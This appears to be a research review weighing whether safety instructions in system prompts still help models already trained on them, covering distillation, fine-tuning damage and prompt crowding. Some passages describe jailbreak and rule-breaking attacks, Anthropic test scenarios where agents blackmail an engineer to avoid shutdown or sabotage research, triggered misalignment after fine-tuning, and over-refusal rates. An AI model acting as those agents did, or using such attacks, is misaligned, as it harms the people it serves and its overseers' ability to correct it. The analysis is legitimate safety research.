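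The risk of disclosure presumably depends on how the company trains the policy in. Claude may have seen the wording itself, perhaps many times, since Askell has said that Anthropic trained it on the document, including in supervised training. After plain context distillation, which trains only on answers, a user could probably get the model to describe its habits but not to recite the policy. With deliberative alignment the risk falls somewhere in between, because a model that can recall the rules for its own use may also recite them to a user.

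A provider with a rule that must stay private would do better to put it in a separate checker than in the prompt. Users can still probe a checker to find out what it blocks, but it never sends them text, so they can't get it to repeat its instructions.

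## Experiments that add safety prompts to trained models

A short safety block adds few tokens and contains little confidential information, so the case for leaving it in the prompt depends mostly on whether it still improves the replies of a model trained on the policy. The direct test is to run that model on the same requests with and without the policy in its prompt. Running the same comparison on a model that was not trained on the policy would show how much of the prompt's effect training already provides. Few published experiments report all four scores, and several leave out one of the two for the trained model.

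### A written policy for GPT-5-Mini

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI further trained GPT-5-Mini, a small commercial model, on the instruction hierarchy. Each exercise gave the model a simple rule in a high-ranking message, such as never revealing a PIN, and a second model wrote a lower-ranking message meant to make it break the rule. The second model could test drafts on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revise them. A short program then checked whether GPT-5-Mini's reply had kept the rule. The exercises left out jailbreaks, the prompts people write to get harmful answers out of a model, because a program can't reliably grade the replies.

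The researchers then tested the model on difficult conversations about sensitive subjects, chosen to resemble real use. They wrote a policy for each type of forbidden content, such as harassment, and put it in the system message. The share of unsafe replies fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and the model stayed about as helpful. A single policy covering every type of content gave the same improvement.

The retrained model scored 0.7% with the policy in its prompt. The original model scored 6.6%, but it is unclear whether its prompt also included the policy. Deciding whether to keep the policy in the prompt requires the retrained model's score without it, which the text doesn't include. In a caption, Guo and colleagues write that adding a policy to the retrained model's prompt substantially improved safety and largely preserved helpfulness.

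One of their tables may contain the missing score. It compares different mixes of training exercises, and the model trained on the full mix has an average safety score of 95.7%, or 4.3% unsafe. That doesn't match the 0.7%, so it may have been measured without the policy in the prompt. If so, the policy prevented about five in six of the unsafe replies that remained after training, compared with one in five in the earlier correlated-failure example. But the table doesn't specify what was in the prompt, and a different way of averaging could also explain the mismatch.

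Even a gain of five in six would be weak evidence for keeping a second copy of a policy in the prompt, because the extra training taught the model to obey system messages, not the policy itself. The researchers then put safety rules in the system message. This training makes such rules work better, so a provider that uses it has more reason to write them into the prompt. A model trained on the policy itself, as in deliberative alignment, might gain much less from also having it in the prompt.

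The small loss in helpfulness also depended on the training. One set of training exercises consisted of harmless requests reworded to look forbidden, and refusing them counted as a failure. When Guo and colleagues left that set out, the safety score rose from 95.7% to 97.4%, but the helpfulness score dropped from 77.3% to 61.3%. A policy that causes few false refusals in this model could therefore cause many more in a model trained without such exercises.

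### Repeating a rule the model has learned

In the same paper, Guo and colleagues also tried restating the hierarchy itself, which is a closer match to a restated instruction. They tested five add-ons on both the original and the retrained model. Two add text to the prompt. One of these, known as the sandwich defense, repeats the higher-ranked instruction after the lower-ranked message, and the other describes the hierarchy in the system prompt. The remaining three run the model a second time, one to check a reply, one to rewrite it and one to choose the best of four.

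Most of the five add-ons made the original model better at keeping higher-ranked rules under attack. The sandwich defense did this with only a slight loss on tests of general ability. On the retrained model, small gains in robustness came with larger losses in general ability, and some add-ons made both worse. Results for individual add-ons appear only in a plot, and the harmful ones aren't named in the text, so the evidence is stronger for the add-ons as a group than for either kind of extra text.

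The likely reason is that the retrained model had few failures left to fix. It failed in about 6% of cases, compared with 16% for the original. The remaining attacks succeed even though the model has learned the hierarchy, so describing the hierarchy in the prompt probably does little to help it resist them.

The check on the finished reply did better, cutting human attackers' success from 11.7% to 7.1% of tasks. In that test, 127 remote workers competed for a bounty, usually $510, shared among those who got a particular model to break a particular type of rule. Against the original model, they succeeded on 36.2% of tasks. With the check, successes fell from about 31 to about 19, in roughly 265 tasks each, and a difference of that size could still be chance. An automated attacker provides some support for the gain, since it made slower progress against the retrained model when the check was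 in place. The workers never attacked a retrained model that had extra instructions in its prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether prompt text or the check works better.

### Two small models under eight prompts

A smaller experiment, which a student ran for a Harvard course on AI safety, did test a safety-trained model with and without a safety prompt. It used two reasoning models with 8 billion weights each, both trained to imitate the larger DeepSeek-R1. One had little safety training, and the other, RealSafe-R1, had extra safety training inspired by deliberative alignment.

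The student wrote three prompts. The shortest asked the model in a few sentences to be helpful, honest and harmless, another listed eight principles, and the longest had thirty lines of rules. The student tested each model with no prompt and with every combination of the three, which makes eight settings. In each setting, the model received 200 harmful requests, 200 harmless requests that sound risky and 100 general-knowledge questions. The student ran all the tests three times with fresh samples.

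Every prompt made the lightly trained model refuse far more harmful requests. With a suitable prompt, it came within 5% of RealSafe-R1's refusal rate. It also refused about half as many of the hardest harmless requests as RealSafe-R1 did, and between a fifth and a tenth as many of the easier ones. It wrongly refused the most requests under the shortest prompt, perhaps because a vague instruction to be harmless doesn't specify which requests to refuse.

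The prompts had a much smaller effect on RealSafe-R1's false refusals, which had almost no room to change. The model already refused 98% to 100% of the hardest harmless requests, which included a question about writing a suspicious-looking email to test a company's spam filter. The result is therefore weak evidence that safety prompts have little effect on safety-trained models.

The comparison between the models has other problems. The lightly trained model is built on Alibaba's Qwen and RealSafe-R1 on Meta's Llama, so they differ in more than their safety training. A limit on reply length often cut off the lightly trained model's answers to the knowledge questions, which makes its general ability look worse than it is. False-refusal rates varied widely between runs, and the student did no significance tests. The hardest set had only 50 requests, so a single reply moves the score by two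 points.

The student also tried the prompts on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These commercial models suit the question better because they had been through their makers' safety training and weren't already refusing nearly everything. Adding the prompts raised refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. On the hardest set, GPT-4o and Claude had their fewest false refusals with the eight principles, while Gemini had its fewest with the thirty rules. All three models are old now, but the results agree with Gupta and Tanwisuth's finding across 13 models that safety prompts mostly make a model more reluctant to answer. The differences between models also suggest that a provider can't rely on another company's tests to choose its wording.

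### When training replaces the prompt

Studies of context distillation compare a model that has the prompt with one trained to reproduce the prompt's effects. They measure how well training can replace the prompt, which also matters when deciding whether to keep it.

Ye and colleagues used hateful text classification as their safety task. The table gives accuracy on 500 test examples for the original model, the original model with a safety prompt, and a model trained on that prompt and then tested without it.

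| Model | No prompt | Safety prompt | Distilled, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7% | 75.3% | 79.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1% | 72.7% | 78.1% |

The distilled model was trained to imitate the prompted one but beat it every time, probably because only the distilled model had practised on thousands of similar examples. Ye and colleagues give the same explanation for a similar result in their mathematics tests. The table therefore shows that a small model can do without the prompt on a task it has practised. Hate-speech classification is also an easier setting than refusal, because nobody in the test was trying to fool the model.

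Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, come closer to distilling a safety policy. The "safety tax" is the loss of reasoning ability that safety training often causes. Their method is close to that of Ye and colleagues and uses a frozen copy of the model as the teacher. For harmful requests, the copy's prompt includes an instruction that steers it towards refusing, and for harmless requests, one that steers it towards helping. The model in training gets neither instruction.

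The experiment tested the original and trained versions of five small open models, all without a safety prompt. The harmful-reply rate below is an average over three sets of harmful requests, and the false-refusal rate is an average over two sets of harmless ones.

| Model | Harmful replies, before | Harmful replies, after | False refusals, before | False refusals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9% | 15.4% | 1.7% | 6.4% |
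| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2% | 3.9% | 0.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3% | 32.3% | 0.7% | 6.3% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8% | 8.8% | 0.2% | 4.1% |

Harmful replies fell sharply, and false refusals rose in every model. The signal detection measures from earlier distinguish between a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones (d′) and its general reluctance to answer (c). If every reply that wasn't harmful counts as a refusal, c fell by at least 1.0 in all five models, so all of them became much more reluctant to answer. The gain in d′ ranged from 0.04 for Qwen3-1.7B to 0.83 for Qwen3-0.6B. These figures are rough because the original models almost never refused a harmless request, and d′ is sensitive to small changes in refusal rates near zero. Still, training the instructions in had the same main side effect as putting safety instructions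 in the prompt. It barely affected reasoning, with average scores changing by between −3.7 and +2.5 points.

Fu and colleagues also found that how well an instruction works as a prompt predicts how much safer a model becomes when trained on it. They wrote 30 candidate instructions and measured how often each one, placed in the prompt, turned an unsafe reply into a safe one. In each of three models, they distilled three instructions with different success rates, and the ones that worked better as prompts left a safer model after training. Three instructions per model is a small sample, but the test takes little compute, and a provider can run it before training.

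The trained models remained vulnerable to persistent attackers. Fewer than 1% of attempts with human-written jailbreak templates succeeded against the distilled Qwen3-8B, but at least one template worked for 61.6% of the 159 harmful behaviours tested. To be useful, a policy in the prompt would have to stop some of these remaining attacks.

Neither paper's main results include a distilled model with its prompt restored, so they don't show whether the prompt still helps. Restoring it could even do harm. Distillation has already moved the unprompted model towards the prompted one's behaviour, and adding the prompt might make it more cautious than the teacher. False refusals are already at 4% to 12% in Fu and colleagues' models, so extra caution would be a serious drawback.

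The mathematics study by Lu and colleagues also has a gap. One model came to depend on its helper prompts, and they tested it only without those prompts. Testing it with them would match the situation of a provider that trains with the production prompt and then keeps using it.

### Instructions used only to write the training data

Anthropic has applied a similar method to much larger models. Its 2025 study of agentic misalignment put AI agents in invented workplaces where they had to choose between accepting a setback and doing something seriously wrong. In one scenario, an engineer is about to shut the agent down, and the agent has found material it could use to blackmail him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained this behaviour out of later models.

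Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaged research and framing someone for a crime. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining very similar temptations, which only cut the rate to 15%. They then generated new examples with extra instructions in the system prompt, and deleted those instructions before training. The most effective instructions told the model to be open about its uncertainty, to argue against rules it finds unjust, and to leave the final decision to humans. Training on the examples generated with them cut the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples cut it to about 1%.

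The assistant resisted the temptation in both sets of examples, but it was more likely to explain why when the instructions were in place. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Their conclusion is similar to OpenAI's argument for training on a model's reasoning about a policy.

A much smaller set of examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, produced the same improvement. In the last step of preparing that set, Claude rewrote each answer with the relevant part of its constitution in view. Without this step, the rate was 19%. The constitution therefore had a large effect through the training data, although it was never in the finished model's prompt during the tests.

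Claude Opus 4.5, the first production model to get the full set of new methods, had a blackmail rate of 0% in these scenarios. Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on situations resembling the test, also had a rate near zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. So a good score on familiar requests is a poor reason to delete a rule that also covers unfamiliar ones. Nobody in this work put the written instructions back into the trained model's prompt, so it is unknown whether the instructions would have helped Sonnet 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

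Other text in the prompt can also weaken the effect of safety training. In one of the sabotage scenarios, Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the safety training attaches partly to the character called Claude. Developers commonly give their assistants other names, so the trained-in policy may work less well in their products than Anthropic's tests suggest.

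### Claude with and without its production prompt

Anthropic has also tested this directly on its own products. Its Transparency Hub, which summarises the system cards (the safety reports that accompany its models), gives some scores both for the model through the API with no system prompt and for the model on claude.ai with the production prompt (Anthropic, 2026). Higher scores are better throughout the table.

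| Test | Model | API, no prompt | claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics: equal treatment of both sides | Sonnet 5 | 86.2% | 95.7% |
| Politics: equal treatment of both sides | Sonnet 5.5 | 97.9% | 99.0% |
| Politics: acknowledges other views | Sonnet 5 | 45.7% | 52.9% |
| Politics: acknowledges other views | Sonnet 5.5 | 41.4% | 60.2% |
| Elections: single harmful requests | Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% |
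| Elections: single harmful requests | Haiku 5.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Elections: long conversations | Haiku 4.5 | 93% | 87% |
| Elections: long conversations | Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 98% |

The politics test has 1,350 pairs of requests that ask for the same thing from opposite sides, and another Claude model grades the answers. The claude.ai prompt tells Claude to engage even-handedly across viewpoints. The prompt raised scores for equal treatment by 9.5 points for Sonnet 5 but only 1.1 points for its successor. It raised scores for acknowledging other views by 7.2 points for Sonnet 5 and 18.8 points for the successor, which scored slightly lower than Sonnet 5 without a prompt. A provider that looked only at equal treatment might conclude that better training had made the instruction mostly unnecessary, but deleting it would lose the larger gain in acknowledging other views.

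Political balance is more a quality rule than a safety rule, since a one-sided essay on healthcare seldom hurts anyone. The election tests do cover safety, with requests to spread false information about how to vote or to frighten people out of voting. On single requests, the models already had perfect scores without the prompt, so adding it couldn't improve them. In the long conversations, where another model plays a user who keeps trying to get Claude to break the rules, both Haiku models did worse with the prompt than without it.

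The drop for Haiku 4.5, from 93% to 87%, nearly doubles its failure rate. But if the test had about 100 conversations, a six-point difference could easily be chance, and the one-point difference for Haiku 5.5 means very little. Still, the results count against assuming that a production prompt can only help. They also differ from Anthropic's reported result for Opus 5, where the safety instructions helped in long conversations too.

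None of these pairs isolates the safety text. The claude.ai prompt covers many subjects, and any of its instructions might have caused a gain or a loss. Each model also has its own core prompt, so the difference between Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 may partly reflect a change in the prompt. A cleaner test would remove only the safety text.

Anthropic's findings on mental health favour the prompt more clearly. Without it, Claude Mythos 5.1 sometimes implied that self-harm works as a way of coping, even while discouraging it. Before launch, Anthropic added a line to the claude.ai prompt telling Claude not to describe self-harm as effective, and reports that this partly solved the problem. Mythos 5.1 was also already less likely than Mythos 5 to suggest substitutes such as holding ice cubes, which clinicians dispute. The prompt repeats this trained behaviour by telling Claude not to suggest substitutes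 that involve physical discomfort, and Anthropic judged that this reinforced the improvement.

Safety instructions already in a prompt can also reduce problems that first appear in a new model. Opus 5.5 was more likely than Opus 5 to comment on users' bodies when they shared photographs, for example on whether a waist was slim enough for modelling. The default claude.ai prompt reduced this behavior, although Anthropic had added nothing about disordered eating for that release. If Anthropic had removed the existing instructions because earlier models behaved well, it would have had to notice the new problem and write them again.

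Suicide and self-harm seems to be the area that depends most on the system prompt, but the Hub's recent summaries don't include a complete pair of scores for it, with and without the prompt. Anthropic has described running its suicide and self-harm evaluations without the system prompt to get a clearer view of the model's own tendencies. For long conversations on the subject, the Hub gives scores only for claude.ai: 82% for Sonnet 4.6, 85% for Opus 4.8, 90% for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, and 96% for Fable 5. Before Anthropic updated the claude.ai prompt, it had found Fable 5 worse than its predecessors at some of these conversations. The prompt is the most likely reason for the improvement, and an API score for Fable 5 on the same test would show how much of the 96% depends on it.

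## Whether a prompt protects a model damaged by fine-tuning

Most of the comparisons so far involve models whose safety training is intact. A policy in the prompt may be more useful if fine-tuning later weakens that training. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to make it better at one job.

*SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) describes how companies sell fine-tuning. The provider trains a model to refuse harmful requests and hosts it. A customer uploads a file of examples, and the service runs a short second round of training on them. The provider doesn't repeat the expensive safety training afterwards, so it assumes the refusals survive.

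### Why harmless examples weaken refusals

Suppose a customer fine-tunes a model on 5,000 solved maths problems. Every example rewards answering straight away, and none contains a request the model should refuse. Training changes the weights that help with the maths, including some that refusals depend on, and nothing in the data restores them. Refusals may be especially easy to disturb because safety training can act mainly on the first few words of a reply, according to earlier research cited in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026).

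The content of the training examples seems to affect safety more than the act of training does. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), models trained on their own answers to harmless questions scored much lower for harm than models trained on human answers. A model's own answers contain little that is new to it, so training on them changes its weights less.

According to *DataShield* (2026), harmful and harmless requests remain clearly separate in a model's internal state after harmless fine-tuning, and the model becomes less safe because it is more inclined to comply. In the signal detection terms used earlier, the damaged model can apparently still tell the requests apart about as well as before (d′ is similar) but is less willing to refuse (c is higher). A safety prompt mostly lowers c, so it suits this kind of damage.

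### Training without the safety prompt, then restoring it

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, 2024) tested whether a prompt can make up for the damage. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2-Chat, with 7 billion weights, on school maths problems, medical conversations (ChatDoctor) and a general set of instructions (OpenOrca). They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on the maths problems. All the training data was meant to be harmless. The safety prompt was the one Meta wrote for Llama 2, which asks the model to be helpful, respectful, honest and safe.

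They tried each model with the prompt in training only, in testing only, in both and in neither. The table gives the attack success rate on 400 direct harmful requests, counting an attack as successful only if GPT-4 gave the reply the worst of five harm ratings.

| Prompt in training / in testing | Llama 2, maths | Llama 2, medical | Llama 2, OpenOrca | GPT-3.5, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned / no | 2.75% | 4.50% | 2.75% | 27.25% |
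| Not fine-tuned / yes | 0.00% | 1.05% | 0.75% | 0.75% |
| No / no | 11.00% | 3.05% | 36.25% | 22.75% |
| No / yes | 1.08% | 1.50% | 2.50% | 4.50% |
| Yes / no | 6.83% | 1.75% | 18.50% | 36.25% |
| Yes / yes | 18.08% | 3.75% | 21.50% | 27.00% |

Every fine-tuned model was safest when the researchers left the safety prompt out of training and added it for testing, an approach they call "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing". For the maths-trained Llama 2, adding the prompt removed about nine in ten of the harmful replies, compared with one in five in the earlier worked example of correlated failures. The maths score fell from 33.4% to 30.0%, still well above the original model's 20.3% without the prompt.

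Using the same prompt in training and testing is common practice, but it was the least safe arrangement for Llama 2 fine-tuned on maths and medicine. The maths model was safer with the prompt removed. A likely reason is that the model had seen the safety prompt before thousands of ordinary maths problems and had learned that it makes no difference to what follows.

GPT-3.5 behaved differently. Training on maths without the prompt didn't worsen its unprompted score, but its prompted score worsened from 0.75% to 4.50%, or from 3 harmful replies to 18. Fine-tuning weakened the prompt's effect, so a provider can't assume that the prompt will work as well after fine-tuning as before.

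Lyu and colleagues suggest that a model picks up a habit of complying from its training data, which shows most when the input has the same format as the training examples, though they write that their understanding "remains quite limited". In their results, changing the format wasn't enough by itself. When they trained Llama 2 on maths in a plain format and tested it in a different one with no safety text, the attack success rate was 20.50%, higher than the 11.00% in the original format. Training with one safety prompt and testing with another didn't solve the problem either. The prompt apparently has to ask for caution and also be unlike what the model saw during fine-tuning.

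### Harder requests and other repairs

Automated searches for wording that defeats refusals are harder to resist than direct requests. Under this kind of attack, the maths-trained Llama 2 failed 37% of the time without the prompt and 15% with it, while the original model with the prompt failed 2% of the time. Restoring the prompt recovered much of the lost protection, but the attack still succeeded far more often than before the fine-tuning.

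A provider can also reduce the damage by mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data. Lyu and colleagues added 2,483 harmful requests paired with safe replies to the maths problems. With no safety prompt, this lowered Llama 2's attack success rate on direct requests from 11.00% to 0.25%, so a prompt could lower it very little further.

Safety examples in the training data helped less with 100 requests that began like a maths problem and ended by asking for something harmful. Without the prompt, 22 of these succeeded against the model trained only on maths, and 14 succeeded against the model also trained on safety examples. With the prompt restored, 5 and 4 succeeded, respectively, so a provider that can use both the prompt and safety examples has a good reason to. Comparing the prompt with other repairs is harder because researchers rarely test them on the same data. Hossain and colleagues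 found that over 60% of 24 methods had been tested on a combination of datasets that no other method used.

These results don't measure how many more harmless requests the model refuses when the prompt is restored. The helpfulness scores come from tasks such as maths, which include no harmless requests that sound dangerous. If fine-tuning mainly raises c, the prompt should return the model to roughly its old level of caution, but that is a prediction.

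### Small changes to the weights

*Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) offers a different kind of evidence for the prompt. The researchers made random changes of varying size to the weights of six open models and measured how often the altered copies complied with 80 harmful requests. Refusals persisted after small changes but fell sharply once the changes passed a certain size.

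The score below is 100 minus the attack success rate, averaged over the altered copies except those that complied with everything. Higher scores are safer.

| Model | No prompt | Llama 2 prompt | Model's own default prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 80.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.1 | 90.4 | none |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 20.8 | 85.7 | 74.1 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 64.9 | 73.7 | 82.0 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.3 | 56.1 | 80.2 | 82.0 |
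| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 73.6 | 81.6 | 77.4 |

The Llama 2 prompt beat an empty prompt for all six models. It did worse than the default prompt for two of them, so the paper's claim that it "universally enhances safety" is true only in comparison with an empty prompt.

This is weak evidence about fine-tuning, which doesn't change weights at random. Peng and colleagues note that a random direction is nearly at right angles to the path that training takes. A model could tolerate a lot of random noise and still lose its refusals after a small change in the wrong direction.

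Their own fine-tuning test supports that worry. After training on ten harmful examples, Llama 2 complied with 85% of 520 harmful requests, up from 0.2%, even though the researchers kept its usual system prompt in place. But the prompt was also there during training, an arrangement that did badly in Lyu and colleagues' experiment. Neither group reports training a model on harmful data without the prompt and then restoring the prompt, so whether a prompt helps after someone deliberately removes the safety training is still an open question.

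### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have fully rerun Lyu and colleagues' experiment on a newer model. Researchers can't repeat the GPT-3.5 part, because OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of that model. The old percentages are a poor guide to current frontier models. Newer models get more training in obeying system messages, which could make a restored prompt more effective, but fine-tuning could weaken the effect of that training too.

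Later work confirms that the apparent damage depends heavily on the test. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), harmless fine-tuning can make a model look less safe or safer, depending on the benchmark and the grader. Lyu and colleagues' results also vary by test. Their maths-trained Llama 2 failed on 11% of their 400 requests but only 0.26% of an older set.

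Reasoning models show similar damage. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models to imitate another model's reasoning systematically weakened their safety. Latif and colleagues compared VibeThinker-3B, a small open reasoning model, with the chat model it was built from. The reasoning model gave unsafe responses 15.4% of the time, compared with 10.5% for the chat model.

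To repair the damaged model, Latif and colleagues reversed Lyu's method by training with a safety prompt and testing without it, because people who download an open model may not use one. Their method makes 30 slightly altered copies of the model, scores their replies, and moves the model's weights towards the copies that did best, while keeping them close to their starting values. The unsafe rate fell to 9.9%, and the maths score barely changed. A more standard reinforcement learning method with the same safety prompt left the rate at 15.2%, though it used different training data.

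The drop to 9.9% shows that a model trained with a helper prompt doesn't always depend on it, but the result comes from one model and one training run. Latif and colleagues report unsafe rates only without the prompt, so they don't show whether restoring it would have lowered those rates further. A safety prompt helped three reasoning models in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), but those models had not been fine-tuned for the test.

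In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on harmless conversations mixed with code that contained security flaws. When flawed code made up a fifth of the data, the model behaved well on ordinary test questions, but 22.3% of its answers to the same questions were misaligned when a system prompt asked it to format them like code. A safety prompt may likewise hide damage by making the input look less like the training data. A user could then accidentally trigger the misalignment with a request that resembles the training examples.

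A prompt can even trigger the behaviour it forbids. Dubiński and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with a system prompt telling it to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without a system prompt, most of the resulting models almost never claimed to be Hitler. They made the claim much more often when the prompt told them never to adopt unexpected characters, though the rate varied widely between training runs. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the prompts that most strongly brought back suppressed behaviour put the model in an internal state close to the one the training prompt had produced. A safety rule worded like the training prompt is therefore risky.

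### Who controls the prompt

Restoring safety instructions to the prompt helps only if they are there when the trained-in policy fails, and that depends on who writes the fine-tuned model's prompt.

If the provider hosts the model and adds its own system message, safety instructions in that message can act as a backup when fine-tuning weakens the model's safety training. The provider can leave these instructions out of the customer's training examples and add them to every later request, where the customer can't delete them. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more elaborate version. The provider adds a few safety examples to the customer's training file, each starting with the same secret string of 150 random tokens, and puts that string in front of every later request. Eleven such examples restored safety to nearly its original level.

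This case is becoming rarer at OpenAI, which is closing its self-serve fine-tuning. It no longer accepts new customers, and existing ones won't be able to start training jobs from 6 January 2027. Models they have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying models.

A provider can also weaken its own model. Latif and colleagues tested the open OLMo 3 model after successive rounds of its developers' training. On one benchmark, the chat version's unsafe rate rose from 4.8% after the first round of chat training to 9.8% after the last. If a company's later training erodes refusals in this way, the safety text in its production prompt could make up for part of the loss until someone notices. This is the best argument from fine-tuning for keeping the text in a company's own app, because customers' fine-tuning affects only their own copies of the model.

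If the customer controls the prompt, safety text in it protects only customers who want protection. The developer of the homework helper could fine-tune without safety text and add some at launch, which is the situation Lyu and colleagues had in mind. The provider can recommend this in its documentation. But a customer who wants the refusals gone will leave the text out, and the provider's own app prompt won't change that.

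When the weights are public, anyone can delete the prompt, so it can't serve as a safeguard against misuse. The protection has to be in the weights, and Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, tried to put it there during a model's first training. They split the training text into short segments and added a safe or unsafe label after each one, so that the model would learn to judge its own writing and stop if it was unsafe. In a small artificial test world, after harmless fine-tuning, a model trained on filtered text gave harmful answers 43.2% of the time, compared with 2.2% for a model trained with the labels. Attack success also fell substantially in more realistic models with 1.7 billion weights. But Li and colleagues assumed that attackers could fine-tune the model only through a provider's service, whereas someone who has the weights can keep training for as long as they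 like.

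## Tests and audits of crowded or contradictory prompts

A company's safety text shares the production prompt with other instructions, such as those for formatting tables or searching the web. As the prompt grows, instructions can interfere with each other. A redundant instruction repeats another one or asks for something the model does anyway. Two instructions conflict when no reply can satisfy both. A stale instruction was written for an older model, product or fact and no longer fits. A safety rule that repeats the model's training starts out redundant, and becomes stale if the company retrains the model on a revised policy but leaves the old wording in the prompt.

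Most published measurements concern something simpler, the sheer number of instructions, and nearly all of them use artificial rules in place of safety policies.

### How many rules a model can follow

Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, took the system prompt of a real text-adventure chatbot and added 1 to 20 rules, each telling the model to print certain text under a certain condition. They sent messages that triggered the rules and checked the replies with simple programs. The five models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, followed a few rules reasonably well, but their pass rates all fell towards zero as the number grew. The rules didn't contradict each other, and nobody was trying to make the models break them. Real prompts can be just as crowded. Mu and colleagues collected prompts that people had written for custom chatbots and found an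 average of 5.1 pass-or-fail rules in each.

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) introduced a test called IFScale in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* A model must write a business report that includes a list of exact words, each of which counts as one instruction. The list grows from 10 words to 500 in steps of ten, with five runs at each length, and a program searches the report for the words. Among 20 models from seven companies, the best included 68% of the words when the list had 500.

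OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost perfectly on lists of up to 150 words or more, then declined. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost accuracy at a steady rate from the start. Small models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku dropped steeply and levelled off at 7% to 15% accuracy. At around 150 to 200 words, models were clearly more likely to miss words late in the list than early ones, but this difference shrank once the list passed 300. So putting a safety rule near the top of a crowded prompt may make a model slightly more likely to follow it.

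The test is now too easy. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) reports a rerun from May 2026, in which the newest models included all 500 words. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI applications, had to build a list of 10,000 words to find where they failed:

| Model | Result on the longer list |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% of words up to 5,000, with one dip at 4,000 |
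| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Very accurate up to 5,000, then often used up its output on reasoning and wrote little or no report |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About half the words at 5,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Began missing words at about 750, and missed nearly half at 2,000 |

Opus 4.7 also refused outright on many runs. Arize traced the refusals to Anthropic's safety filter, which reacted to combinations of words such as "anthrax" and "cyanide". Arize then removed the dangerous words from its list. Safety instructions that name what they forbid could trigger a filter in the same way, though a provider can presumably exempt its own prompt.

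Results are much worse with harder rules. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models for a short essay that had to follow 10 to 160 rules at once. Five rules were always included: a word-count range, a fixed first word, a fixed closing sentence, a set number of paragraphs and no exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. The table shows how often replies followed every rule, with each figure based on 160 replies.

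| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Part of the fall would happen even if the model followed each rule just as reliably in a longer list. If a model follows each of N rules with probability q, and the failures are independent, it follows all of them with probability q^N. Sonnet 5 followed all ten rules in 93.8% of its replies, which implies a q of about 99.4%. With the same q, 77% of its replies would be perfect at forty rules. The real figure was 23.8%, which implies a q of about 96.5%. So its chance of breaking any given rule rose from 0.6% to 3.5% as the list grew. The true rise is probably larger, because the five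 fixed rules were the hard ones, and they made up half the list at ten rules but only an eighth at forty.

Arize's models were mostly stronger than Eliav's, but the two tests also used different rules. Adding a word to a business report with no length limit is easy, whereas adding forty words to an essay with a word limit makes the other rules harder to keep. Eliav also tried moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message. This helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to Sonnet 5, so the system prompt isn't reliably the better place for an instruction.

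These results apply only loosely to safety policies. A keyword or word-count rule applies to every reply, while a drug rule applies only when drugs come up, so usually at most one paragraph in a block of twenty safety paragraphs is relevant to a given reply. The adventure-game rules are the most similar in form to safety policies, because the model had to find the one rule that a message triggered. Mu and colleagues suspect that reasoning models are particularly good at this, since OpenAI's o3-mini did especially well on the test.

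Models also haven't been trained to follow the artificial rules. A model that overlooks the weapons line in its prompt has still learned to refuse weapons requests, but training won't make up for an overlooked line about goblins or a newly banned substance. Crowding is therefore a greater risk to hotfixes and style rules than to restated safety rules. Deleting restated rules to relieve crowding would help the model follow the instructions that exist only in the prompt.

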